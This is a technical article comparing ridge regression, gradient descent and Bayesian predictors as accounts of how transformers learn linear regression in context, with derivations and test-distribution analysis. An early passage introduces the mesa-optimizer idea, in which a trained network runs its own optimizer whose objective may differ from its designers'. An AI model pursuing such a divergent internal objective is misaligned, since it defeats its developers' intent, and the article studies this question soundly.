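# Test distributions that separate ridge regression, gradient descent and Bayesian predictors in transformer in-context learning

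## In-context linear regression and the predictors being compared

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to pick up a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, a large language model given a few French words and their English translations will usually translate the next French word. It is hard to study how a language model computes the answer from the examples, because nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in its training text. Researchers therefore turned to linear regression, where the good answers have formulas, and trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) only on regression problems. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) established this approach in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, where their network predicted about as accurately as least squares on regression problems it had not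 seen before. Other groups then asked which method the network was using, and their answers included least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

The choice between these names matters because of an idea from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that itself runs an optimization algorithm, and warned that its internal objective could differ from the one its designers trained it on. A transformer that fits a regression by gradient descent while reading its prompt would be a small, concrete example. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", partly because their predictions matched those of gradient descent. They acknowledged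 that the underlying algorithms could still differ, so they also compared network weights. A follow-up by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the claim to next-token prediction, using matched loss curves and probes of the network's activations. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, though, whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour, so matching outputs can only be part of the case. The question is still disputed. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) sums up most earlier work as finding that the transformer's solver is basically gradient descent, while *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) calls the experimental evidence for this "still unclear".

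### The experiment

A task is one weight vector w with d entries. The experimenter draws it from N(0, τ²I), which means that each entry is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance τ². Next come n inputs x₁, …, xₙ from N(0, I), and a label for each:

yᵢ = w·xᵢ + εᵢ, with noise εᵢ from N(0, σ²).

The prompt is the sequence x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ followed by a query input x, and it does not include w. The transformer outputs a prediction ŷ of the query's label, and training adjusts the network's own weights, which are separate from w, to reduce the squared error (ŷ − y)². Because the transformer processes the sequence from left to right, a single pass predicts every label from the pairs before it, and the loss averages the squared error over all these predictions. The same network is therefore trained to predict from any number of examples between 0 and n. In the basic version,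 each sequence uses a newly drawn w.

Garg and colleagues used d = 20, τ = 1 and no noise. They trained a 12-layer network with 9.5 million parameters for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 prompts. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero scores about 1. Exact least squares reaches zero error at 20 examples. Recalling a weight vector from training cannot explain the network's low error, because it saw 32 million of them and even the best one for a given test prompt would leave an error of about 0.2.

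Later groups varied the setup. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, mostly used d = 8 and 40 pairs, with and without noise. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, also used d = 8, with 16 examples and σ² = 0.25, and limited the number of pretraining tasks. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues drew inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, and most of their networks had only attention layers. "Trained transformer" therefore refers to rather different models in this literature, and some disagreements about the algorithm arise from those differences.

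### Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent

The inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and the labels form a vector y. Each predictor below uses the prompt to compute an estimate ŵ of the task, then outputs ŵ·x.

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weights that minimize the prompt's squared error ‖Xw − y‖². When the examples pin the weights down, which takes at least d of them, the answer is

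ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

With fewer examples than dimensions infinitely many weight vectors fit equally well, and OLS here means the one of smallest norm.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimizes ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², and the solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The inverse in the ridge solution exists for any λ > 0, regardless of the number of examples. As λ approaches zero, the ridge weights approach the OLS weights, or the smallest-norm OLS solution when there are fewer examples than input dimensions.

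Gradient descent gets to its answer by steps. On the loss ½‖Xw − y‖², starting from w₀ = 0 and with step size η, the rule is

wⱼ₊₁ = wⱼ − ηXᵀ(Xwⱼ − y).

The first step gives w₁ = ηXᵀy, which is just η times the sum of the products yᵢxᵢ. The second gives w₂ = 2ηXᵀy − η²XᵀXXᵀy, and after k steps

wₖ = η[I + (I − ηXᵀX) + … + (I − ηXᵀX)ᵏ⁻¹]Xᵀy.

If η is small enough, the weights converge to OLS as k grows. The candidate in this literature is few-step gradient descent, which stops well before that. (Some papers divide the loss by n, which only rescales η.)

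One gradient step is a serious candidate because of how attention works. An attention layer sums contributions from the earlier tokens, weighting each by an inner product with the current one. Without the softmax, the function that normalizes those weights, a single layer can compute the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which is the prediction of one gradient step up to the factor η. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that on standard Gaussian data, the layer that minimizes the loss implements one gradient step. Their proof first shows that minimizing the loss means matching ridge regression's predictions as closely as possible. The layer cannot compute the matrix inverse that ridge regression requires, and one gradient step is the closest it can come.

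Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the step by a matrix A:

ŵ = ηAXᵀy for one step,

with A fixed during training and the same for every prompt. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out the best matrix for one layer without softmax, for noise-free labels and τ = 1. Suppose the inputs have variances s₁, …, s_d along their principal directions. Then ηA multiplies direction i by

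1 / [(n + 1)sᵢ + s₁ + … + s_d],

so directions in which the inputs vary a lot get short steps. If all the variances equal 1, every direction gets the same factor, 1/(n + d + 1), and preconditioned gradient descent reduces to the plain kind. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions the best step size is 1/25.

All these formulas multiply Xᵀy by a matrix, but they differ in how that matrix depends on the prompt. Ridge regression computes a new inverse from each prompt's inputs. (OLS uses a pseudoinverse when there are too few examples.) One gradient step, preconditioned or not, uses a matrix fixed during training. Several steps use a polynomial in XᵀX, which depends on the prompt but only approximates the inverse. Most tests that separate the predictors exploit this difference.

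### Bayesian predictors and their priors

The remaining candidates start from the question of what the best possible prediction is. Before the prompt arrives, a prior p(w) says how likely each task is. The examples turn the prior into a posterior, the distribution of w in the light of the prompt. Under squared error no guess beats the average label under that posterior, which is ŵ·x with

ŵ = ∫ w p(w) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) dw / ∫ p(w) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) dw.

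This is the Bayes-optimal predictor, and it requires specifying a prior and a noise model. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that its error is a lower bound on the error of every in-context method, including transformers.

Fill in the Gaussian prior N(0, τ²I) and Gaussian noise of variance σ². The posterior density is then proportional to

exp( −‖y − Xw‖²/2σ² − ‖w‖²/2τ² ) = exp( −[‖Xw − y‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖²] / 2σ² ).

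The square bracket is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². Completing the square turns it into

(w − m)ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)(w − m) + a constant, where m = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

So the posterior is also Gaussian, and its mean m is the ridge solution. The noise variance σ² and prior variance τ² determine the penalty λ, which is larger when the labels are noisier or the weights are typically smaller. In the setting of Raventós and colleagues (σ² = 0.25, τ = 1), λ is 0.25. As the noise goes to zero, so does λ, so OLS is Bayes-optimal in the noise-free experiment of Garg and colleagues. Akyürek and colleagues checked this relation on trained networks by varying σ² and τ². At every setting, the ridge penalty that best fitted the network's predictions was the Bayes-optimal one.

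Now suppose that training uses only M distinct tasks, w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾, over and over. The matching prior puts probability 1/M on each, and the integrals become sums:

ŵ = Σₘ pₘ w⁽ᵐ⁾, with pₘ proportional to exp( −‖y − Xw⁽ᵐ⁾‖² / 2σ² ).

This is the finite-pool Bayes predictor, which Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). It averages the training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt better. Before the first example, it returns the unweighted mean of the pool, whereas ridge returns zero. With M = 1, its estimate does not depend on the prompt. Because it can only average tasks from the pool, it cannot recover a new task that is far from all of them, however many examples the prompt holds.

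Calling a transformer "Bayesian" is therefore informative only if the prior is specified. Ridge regression is the Bayesian predictor under the Gaussian prior. Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" in their title to mean non-Bayesian relative to the M training tasks. The behaviour they describe is close to ridge, so it is approximately Bayesian under the Gaussian prior. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) use clearer terms, calling the finite-pool predictor "memorizing" and ridge "generalizing". Both are Bayesian. How large M must be before a trained network switches from the memorizing predictor to the generalizing one has to be measured, because the formulas do not determine it.

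To illustrate the predictors, let a one-dimensional prompt have inputs 1 and 2 with labels 1 and 3, so that XᵀX = 5 and Xᵀy = 7, and let σ² = 0.25 and τ = 1.

| Predictor | Calculation | Estimate of w | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 7 / 5 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | 7 / 5.25 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.1 | 0.1 × 7 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Two gradient steps, η = 0.1 | 0.7 + 0.1 × (7 − 5 × 0.7) | 1.05 | 2.10 |
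| Finite-pool Bayes, pool {1, 2} | 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 2 | 1.12 | 2.24 |

The gaps depend on the settings. With η = 1/5.25, one gradient step would give exactly the ridge answer for this prompt, but a prompt with other inputs would generally need a different η.

### The prediction difference

To compare a transformer with a candidate, experimenters feed both the same prompts and average the squared gap between their outputs. For predictors f and g and a distribution P of prompts, the prediction difference is

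Δ(f, g; P) = E[(f(prompt) − g(prompt))²], with prompts from P.

For the single prompt in the table, the squared difference from the ridge prediction is 0.02 for OLS, 0.18 for the finite-pool predictor and 1.60 for one gradient step. Akyürek and colleagues introduced this measure to this literature and called it the squared prediction difference. Raventós and colleagues average it over all prompt lengths and divide by d.

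The predictor that best matches a network may still match it poorly. On noise-free prompts, the best network of Akyürek and colleagues stayed within 0.01 of OLS (after division by d) at almost every prompt length, which is a close match. For their one-layer networks, one gradient step was the best match of the predictors they tried, but they describe it as poor in absolute terms. Wurgaft and colleagues use a relative distance, which is 0 when the network agrees with the generalizing predictor and 1 when it agrees with the memorizing one. This is useful for tracking a shift between the two, but a network that resembled neither could still score 0.5, so the relative distance has to be read alongside the absolute distances, which they also report.

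The distribution P belongs to the definition, and a short calculation shows how much hangs on it. Write b for the Bayes-optimal predictor of the training distribution. Because b is the average label given the prompt, the cross term in the squared error of any other predictor f vanishes, and

E[(f − y)²] = E[(b − y)²] + Δ(f, b; P_train).

A network's excess loss on the training distribution is its prediction difference from b there. Any network trained close to the minimum loss must therefore agree closely with b on ordinary training prompts, however it computes its answer. The equation does not guarantee agreement on prompts from any other distribution. When each sequence has a new task drawn from a Gaussian, b is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ².

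## Why the standard Gaussian test cannot identify the predictor

A transformer trained to near-minimal loss on Gaussian tasks must agree with ridge regression on ordinary Gaussian prompts. Several other candidate predictors give similar predictions on these prompts, so this agreement does little to distinguish them from ridge regression. How similar the predictions are depends mainly on how unequal the eigenvalues of XᵀX are, so it helps to write each predictor in the eigenvector basis of that matrix.

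### Shrinkage factors

The eigenvectors of XᵀX are d perpendicular directions in input space. The eigenvalue s of a direction is the sum of the squared components of the prompt's inputs along it. The labels give a good estimate of w's component in that direction if s is large, and no information about it if s is zero. The eigenvalues vary from prompt to prompt, and with n standard Gaussian inputs their average is about n.

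Take one eigenvector of length 1 and let c be the component of Xᵀy along it. In this direction the OLS weights have the component c/s and the ridge weights have c/(s + λ). For gradient descent, the sum in the previous section becomes a geometric series:

ηc[1 + (1 − ηs) + … + (1 − ηs)ᵏ⁻¹] = (c/s)[1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ].

So each method multiplies the OLS component by a shrinkage factor, the fraction of that component that the predictor keeps. This factor depends only on s and the method's settings.

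| Predictor | Shrinkage factor |
|---|---|
| OLS | 1 |
| Ridge regression | s / (s + λ) |
| One gradient step | ηs |
| k gradient steps | 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ |

The finite-pool Bayes predictor has no such factor, because it averages whole tasks and does not treat the directions separately.

Ridge regression and gradient descent both shrink most where s is small, but they follow different curves. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, studied gradient flow, the limit of many tiny steps, for which the factor is 1 − e^(−ts), with t the total length of the steps. No choice of λ makes the ridge curve equal to this one at every s. At a single value of s, however, a match is always possible. Setting the ridge factor equal to the factor for k steps gives

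η = [1 − (λ/(s + λ))^(1/k)] / s,

which for one step is just 1/(s + λ). If all the eigenvalues of a prompt are equal, gradient descent with this η therefore makes exactly the ridge prediction, whatever the number of steps.

### An example with two eigenvalues

Suppose that d = 2 and λ = 1, and that one prompt has eigenvalues (20, 20) and another has (39, 1). The inputs in both prompts have the same total squared length, but in the second nearly all of it lies in one direction. The step sizes in the table match ridge regression at s = 20.

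| Predictor | Factors for (20, 20) | Factors for (39, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.952, 0.952 | 0.975, 0.500 |
| One gradient step, η = 1/21 | 0.952, 0.952 | 1.857, 0.048 |
| Two gradient steps, η = 0.0391 | 0.952, 0.952 | 0.725, 0.077 |

On the (20, 20) prompt, ridge regression is indistinguishable from both versions of gradient descent. On the (39, 1) prompt, one gradient step overshoots the least-squares coefficient by 86% in the strong direction and leaves the coefficient in the weak direction close to zero. If the least-squares coefficients are 1 in both directions and the query is standard Gaussian, the squared difference between the ridge and one-step predictions averages 0.98.

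Changing the step size would not remove the gap, because the two factors of a single step are always in the ratio 39 to 1, while those of ridge regression are in the ratio 1.95 to 1. The best step size, η = 0.025, still leaves a difference of 0.23, nearly all of it from the weak direction.

Ali and colleagues proved that, if the steps are small enough, every iterate of gradient descent exactly solves a ridge-type problem in which each direction has its own penalty. After one step, that penalty is 1/η − s. With η = 1/21, it is 1 where s = 20 and 20 where s = 1. Where s = 39 it would be negative, which is the overshoot. They also note that gradient flow, stopped at any time, is Bayes-optimal for a Gaussian prior whose variances depend on the prompt's own inputs. "Gradient descent" and "Bayesian" are therefore not mutually exclusive, and a test between them has to state the prior.

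### How far Gaussian eigenvalues spread

The usual argument that the candidates coincide requires longer prompts than these experiments use. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that if d stays fixed while n grows, the singular values of X all concentrate around √n, so X behaves like a scaled orthogonal matrix. One gradient step with η = 1/(n + λ) then comes close to ridge regression.

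For large d and n, the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n fill the interval from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², according to the Marchenko–Pastur law (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2010, *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*).

| Prompt length | Smallest s/n | Largest s/n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2d | 0.086 | 2.91 | 34 |
| n = 10d | 0.47 | 1.73 | 3.7 |

The law describes a limit, but it is also a fair guide for small matrices. Rudelson and Vershynin quote a theorem of Gordon that, for any n ≥ d, the expected singular values of a Gaussian matrix lie between √n − √d and √n + √d. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions, these bounds are about 1.2 and 6.8. So at n = 2d the largest and smallest eigenvalues are about as unequal as in the (39, 1) prompt, and even at n = 10d they are not nearly equal.

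One gradient step is therefore a poor copy of ridge regression on standard prompts. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, derived the best single step when the labels are noisy. For standard Gaussian inputs it is η = 1/(n + d + 1 + λ), and its expected squared error, above the unavoidable noise σ², is

τ²d(d + 1 + λ) / (n + d + 1 + λ).

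In the setting of Raventós and colleagues (d = 8, n = 16, σ² = 0.25, τ = 1) this is 2.93. The same quantity for OLS is σ²d/(n − d − 1) = 0.29, and ridge regression does slightly better than OLS. Because ridge regression is Bayes-optimal here, subtracting its error from another predictor's gives the prediction difference between the two. The next table lists these differences, divided by d.

| Predictor | Difference from ridge regression, per dimension |
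|---|---|
| OLS | less than 0.004 |
| Gradient flow stopped at t = 1/λ | less than 0.008 |
| One gradient step, best η | 0.33 |

The bound for gradient flow comes from Ali and colleagues, who proved that with the best stopping time its error is at most 1.22 times that of ridge regression with the best penalty, whatever the inputs. In their simulations the two were usually closer. With 1,000 Gaussian examples in 500 dimensions, the error of gradient flow never exceeded that of ridge regression by more than 4% when they compared solutions of equal norm, though the excess reached 42% under the cruder pairing λ = 1/t. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) includes a case with 40 examples in 100 dimensions where early-stopped gradient descent did about as well as the best ridge penalty.

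Gradient flow takes infinitely many steps, though, and the candidate in this literature takes only a few. How many are enough? Let the labels be noise-free and τ = 1, and let every step have its own size, as separate layers of a transformer could arrange. After k steps the missing fraction of the coefficient in a direction is (1 − η₁s)(1 − η₂s)…(1 − ηₖs). Choosing the step sizes to minimize the mean square of this product over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution gives a simple answer. With r = n/d, the difference from OLS per dimension is

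1 / (1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ).

At n = 2d, the gap to OLS is 0.33 after one step, 0.14 after two and 0.008 after six. At n = 10d, it is 0.09 after one step and 0.009 after two. A 12-layer network has room for six steps at one layer each, so few-step gradient descent can come within 0.01 of OLS on standard prompts, though it needs about six steps at n = 2d.

Heavy noise also makes the candidates' predictions similar. If λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, s/(s + λ) is roughly s/λ, which is the factor of one gradient step with η = 1/λ. With d = 8 and n = 16 as before but σ² = 100, the difference per dimension between ridge regression and the best single step falls from 0.33 to below 0.01. The noise level therefore matters when interpreting the claim by Wu and colleagues, in their abstract, that a trained one-layer attention model "closely matches" optimally tuned ridge regression. By their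 own formula, the model's error at σ² = 0.25 is about ten times that of ridge regression.

The standard Gaussian test can rule out one gradient step as the predictor when the labels have little noise. But it cannot distinguish between OLS, ridge regression and a well-tuned run of gradient descent unless the network is accurate enough to resolve differences of less than 0.01.

### The experiments of Akyürek and colleagues

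Akyürek and colleagues made the best-known attempt to identify the predictor from such data. They first proved that a transformer can in principle carry out either kind of method. A fixed number of layers is enough to take one gradient step on one example, or to update the ridge solution with one new example. They then trained networks and asked which textbook predictor each one resembled.

Akyürek and colleagues used two measures of agreement. The first is the squared difference between two predictors' outputs. The second, the implicit linear weight difference, is the squared distance between their weight vectors, averaged over prompts. To get the network's weight vector, they fixed a prompt, collected the network's predictions at many query inputs, and fitted a linear model to them by least squares. If both predictors are linear in the query, the two measures are equal under standard Gaussian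 queries, because the mean of ((ŵ₁ − ŵ₂)·x)² is ‖ŵ₁ − ŵ₂‖². The second measure then adds no information, and otherwise it compares only the predictors' linear parts. The network was not purely linear, since they report in an appendix that a linear fit described its predictions less well on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. Every candidate in this literature is linear in the query, so none reproduces that behaviour exactly.

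Their main network had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and 4 attention heads, the settings with the lowest validation loss in a search. On noise-free problems with d = 8 they compared it with

- averages over the three nearest neighbours of the query,
- one gradient step on the whole prompt,
- one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which takes a step on each example in turn,
- ridge regression with various penalties, and
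- OLS.

OLS was the closest by both measures, with the match to within 0.01 per dimension mentioned earlier. The network's predictions followed the smallest-norm solution even on prompts with fewer than eight examples. Akyürek and colleagues correctly suggested that this happened because the training tasks came from a Gaussian centred on zero, for which the smallest-norm solution is the best guess. A network with low loss therefore had to behave this way.

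The sweep over σ² and τ² averaged results across prompts with fewer than eight examples, and the best-fitting ridge penalty was always the Bayes-optimal one. This is good evidence that training worked across the whole range of settings and that the match was not an accident of one setting. It is weaker evidence about which method the transformer uses, since any procedure that reached the minimum loss would have given the same result.

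The experiment on depth is more informative, because shallow networks did not reach the minimum. It used noise-free data, where OLS is optimal.

| Layers | Nearest predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the match was poor in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | OLS |

A similar shift appeared when they varied the hidden size. Networks came close to ridge-like solutions once the hidden size reached 16 for d = 8 and 32 for d = 16. For each dimension from 1 to 20, they also looked for the smallest network that was closer to OLS than to ridge regression with λ = 0.1. A single attention head was enough in every dimension, but the required depth and hidden size rose in jumps with dimension.

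Akyürek and colleagues describe these regimes as "algorithmic phase transitions", but the shrinkage factors suggest a more cautious reading of the middle one. A network with too few layers to solve the regression fully will probably fall short most in the directions where s is small. A ridge penalty has a similar effect, and so do several steps of gradient descent. Akyürek and colleagues did not include several steps on the whole prompt among their predictors, so ridge regression may have fit best at 2 to 4 layers because the most similar predictor was missing.

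Finally, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, which are small auxiliary networks, to recover the vector Xᵀy and the OLS weights from the hidden layers of a network trained on problems with d = 4. The probes could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12. Probes with one hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the network stored both quantities in a nonlinear form. As a control, they probed a network trained with w fixed at all ones, a task that does not require the prompt's examples, and the probes did much worse. These results make it more plausible that the main network builds up a regression solution in stages. But ridge regression and gradient descent both start from Xᵀy, and both end near the OLS weights when there is little noise, so finding these two quantities is not evidence for one method over the other.

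The paper acknowledges that agreement in behaviour does not show how the network computes its answer. Some later summaries are less careful. For example, the survey *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) cites the paper as showing that transformers "can learn to implement the ridge regression estimator".

### What a separating test needs

A good test makes the candidate predictors differ by more than the network's approximation error while staying as close as possible to the training data. Both requirements can be stated fairly precisely.

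Let D be the mean squared difference between two candidates' predictions on the test prompts, and let ε be the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of the candidate it follows. Root-mean-square distances obey the triangle inequality, so the network's distance from the wrong candidate is at least √D − √ε. This distance is guaranteed to exceed √ε, the network's distance from the right candidate, only if D > 4ε. With ε = 0.01 per dimension, as in the match with OLS, D must exceed 0.04. D is 0.33 between one gradient step and ridge regression at n = 16, well above this threshold, but it is less than 0.004 between OLS and ridge regression, which is too small to guarantee that the test can tell them apart.

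The standard test would be more informative if the networks were more accurate. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained transformers with up to 64 layers on regression problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. The error levelled off near 10⁻⁸, with very little gain from 32 to 64 layers. Gradient descent run to convergence was almost a million times more accurate. An error of 10⁻⁸ is small enough to resolve most of the gaps discussed above, so the standard test would reveal a good deal about which function such a network computes on ordinary prompts. It would still not show how the network computes that function, or what happens on unusual prompts.

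Unusual prompts are a separate problem because training hardly constrains them. Gaussian data contain every kind of prompt in principle, including very skewed ones, but a rare kind contributes little to the average loss. Suppose that a certain kind of prompt makes up one in a thousand of the training prompts. A network whose average difference from ridge regression is 0.01 could be off by as much as 10 on that kind. More generally, if no prompt is more than C times as likely under the test distribution Q as under the training distribution P, then

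Δ(f, b; Q) ≤ C · Δ(f, b; P).

If C is small, the network must be close to the Bayes-optimal predictor b on the test prompts, so the outcome is known in advance. If C is huge, the network may fail because training did not require it to be accurate there. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues scaled the problems up by a factor of ten, and a transformer's error grew by a factor of 10⁸ while gradient descent stayed accurate. A departure from ridge regression is therefore weak evidence for gradient descent, or for any other predictor, unless the network's predictions also move close to that predictor's. This is why the smallest change that separates the candidates is preferable.

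### Changing the prompts and changing the training

An experimenter can change the test prompts given to a trained network or train a new network on a different distribution. These two methods separate different pairs of candidate predictors.

Changing the prompts can separate predictors whose formulas differ. For instance, skewed inputs spread out the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which reveals gradient descent with too few steps. But when the training prior is N(0, τ²I) and the noise level is fixed, ridge regression and the Bayes-optimal predictor are the same function. The previous section derived the posterior mean by completing the square, which works for every X and y, so the two predictors agree on every prompt, including prompts with skewed inputs or wrong labels. If the test labels are noisier than the training labels, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the new noise level is still ridge regression,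 with a larger λ.

Changing the input distribution does not separate ridge regression from Bayesian prediction either. The posterior over w depends on the inputs in the prompt but not on the distribution that produced them, as long as the inputs are drawn independently of w. Separating the two requires changing the prior over tasks or the noise. Akyürek and colleagues varied both in their sweep, but only from one Gaussian to another, which changes λ while the two predictors remain identical. They differ when the training tasks come from a finite pool. They also differ under a mixture of noise levels, such as the one Bai and colleagues trained on, because the Bayes-optimal predictor then has to estimate the noise level from the prompt, and ridge regression with a single λ cannot do that.

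Changing the training distribution lets experimenters test the network on the kind of data it was trained on, so unfamiliar prompts cannot explain a mismatch. But the result then concerns a different network. A transformer that must learn to weigh noise levels may have little in common with one trained on a single level. A network with low loss on the new training data must also agree with the new Bayes-optimal predictor there, however it computes its predictions. Some experiments therefore change both the training and test distributions. Raventós and colleagues, for example, trained on a limited pool of tasks and then tested on new tasks from the full Gaussian, where the finite-pool predictor and ridge regression give different answers.

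## Skewed, ill-conditioned and sparse inputs

Gradient descent needs many steps to fit the directions in which the inputs vary little, but methods that invert XᵀX do not. Giving the inputs unequal variances is therefore a simple way to distinguish the two. The covariance matrix Σ gives the variance of the inputs in each direction, and for standard Gaussian data it is the identity. Inputs are skewed if these variances differ, and ill-conditioned if the condition number κ, the largest variance divided by the smallest, is large. Similarly, XᵀX is ill-conditioned if its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest is large.

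### How the predictors respond to unequal variances

If the inputs have variance v along a principal direction, the eigenvalue of XᵀX for that direction is roughly nv in a prompt of n examples.

Plain gradient descent uses the same step size η in every direction. Starting from zero weights, one step on n examples recovers a fraction ηnv of the least-squares coefficient in a direction with input variance v, so the fraction is a quarter as large in a direction with a quarter of the variance.

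Preconditioned gradient descent gives each direction its own step size, but training fixes these sizes. Take the best matrix for one layer of linear attention (attention without softmax), as given earlier. Suppose that a direction has variance v in training and u in the test prompt. On average, the predictor then keeps

nu / [(n + 1)v + V],

where V is the sum of the training variances. For long prompts this is close to u/v. That is the right answer if the covariance has not changed, and otherwise it is wrong by the ratio of the two variances.

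Ridge regression, OLS and Newton's method (described below) all work from the prompt's own XᵀX, so they adjust to whatever covariance the prompt has.

For example, let d = 2, n = 45 and τ = 1, with noise-free labels. The two input coordinates have variances 4 and 1 in training, and 1 and 4 in the test prompts. The error is the mean squared error of the prediction, which is 5 when always predicting zero.

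| Predictor | Kept, variances (4, 1) | Error | Kept, variances (1, 4) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain step, best η | 1.00, 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.25, 1.00 | 0.77 |
| One preconditioned step | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.24, 3.53 | 28.7 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.99, 0.98 | under 0.001 | 0.98, 0.99 | under 0.001 |
| OLS | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Preconditioning more than halves the error on the training covariance, but it does far worse than predicting zero when the covariance is swapped after training. Skewed training data therefore separate plain from preconditioned gradient descent, and changing the covariance after training separates preconditioned gradient descent from the methods that invert XᵀX.

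More steps help plain gradient descent, but slowly. The step size must stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue to keep the descent stable in the strongest direction. At half that limit, the fraction of the coefficient still missing in the weakest direction after k steps is (1 − 1/κ)ᵏ. If κ = 100, six steps recover only 6% of that coefficient, and recovering 99% takes 459 steps.

### What one layer of linear attention learns

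The theory for a single layer is nearly complete. The preconditioned step in the table is the optimum that Ahn and colleagues derived for tasks drawn from N(0, I). They point out that the (n + 1)v term in its denominator undoes the skew, while the other term, V, acts as a regularizer, which matters most when the prompt is short.

Mahankali and colleagues reached a similar result under a different prior, N(0, Σ⁻¹), which gives tasks larger weights in directions where the inputs vary less. The best layer then takes one gradient descent step preconditioned by exactly Σ⁻¹. Their proof rescales the inputs to have equal variances, which reduces the problem to the standard Gaussian case.

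Skewed inputs alone cannot separate ridge regression from Bayesian prediction, but here the prior is also skewed, and the Bayes-optimal weights are (XᵀX + σ²Σ)⁻¹Xᵀy. In a prompt where XᵀX = nΣ, this predictor keeps a fraction n/(n + σ²) of the least-squares weight in every direction. Ordinary ridge regression with λ = σ² keeps nv/(nv + σ²) along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue v. With n = 4, σ² = 1 and v = 0.1, the two fractions are 0.80 and 0.29, so testing a network trained under this prior could show which predictor it follows.

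Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, asked whether training actually finds the best layer, and how that layer behaves on unfamiliar prompts. They proved that gradient flow reaches it from a suitable starting point. If the training prompts had N examples, the trained layer predicts

ŷ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ (Xᵀy / n), with Γ = (1 + 1/N)Σ + (V/N)I.

The effect of each kind of shift follows from this formula:

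- **New tasks.** The layer copes with any weight vector, and also with noisy or nonlinear labels. With long prompts, its prediction approaches that of the best linear fit.
- **New queries.** On a long prompt XᵀX/n is close to Σ, which Γ⁻¹ approximately cancels. The prediction is then close to w·x for any query x, provided that the query does not depend on the examples.
- **New input covariance.** XᵀX/n is now close to the new covariance, but Γ still contains the old one. The two no longer cancel, and longer prompts do not help.

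Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer does not implement OLS, even where its predictions resemble those of OLS, because OLS would still be accurate after the third kind of shift.

The formula also predicts a failure without any shift, when the test prompt grows while N stays fixed. With standard Gaussian inputs, d = 20 and N = 40, the layer keeps 40/61, or 66%, of the coefficient however many examples it receives, while ridge regression and OLS would converge to the true coefficient.

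Training on many different covariances does not solve the problem, because no single matrix suits them all. Zhang and colleagues analysed this case, drawing a new set of variances for each prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For long prompts, the trained layer multiplies the coefficient in a direction with variance v by v/3. It therefore fails even on the distribution it was trained on, cutting the coefficient to a third when the variance is 1 and doubling it when the variance is 6.

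### What additional layers can do

Deeper networks are harder to analyse, but for those whose layers leave the inputs unchanged, Ahn and colleagues found a critical point of the training loss at which every layer performs one gradient descent step preconditioned by Σ⁻¹. The gradient of the loss is zero at a critical point, but the loss may not be at its minimum. A network at this point would still depend on the training covariance Σ.

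When they also allowed the layers to transform the inputs, they found another critical point, which for standard Gaussian inputs corresponds to GD++, a variant of gradient descent that von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues had observed in trained networks. Between gradient steps, GD++ replaces each input x by (I − γXᵀX)x, which changes an eigenvalue s of XᵀX to s(1 − γs)². With γ = 1/78, the eigenvalues (39, 1) from the earlier example become (9.75, 0.97), and their ratio falls from 39 to 10. Because the transformation uses the prompt's own XᵀX, it can reduce a skew that was absent from the training data, at least if the new eigenvalues are not too large for γ.

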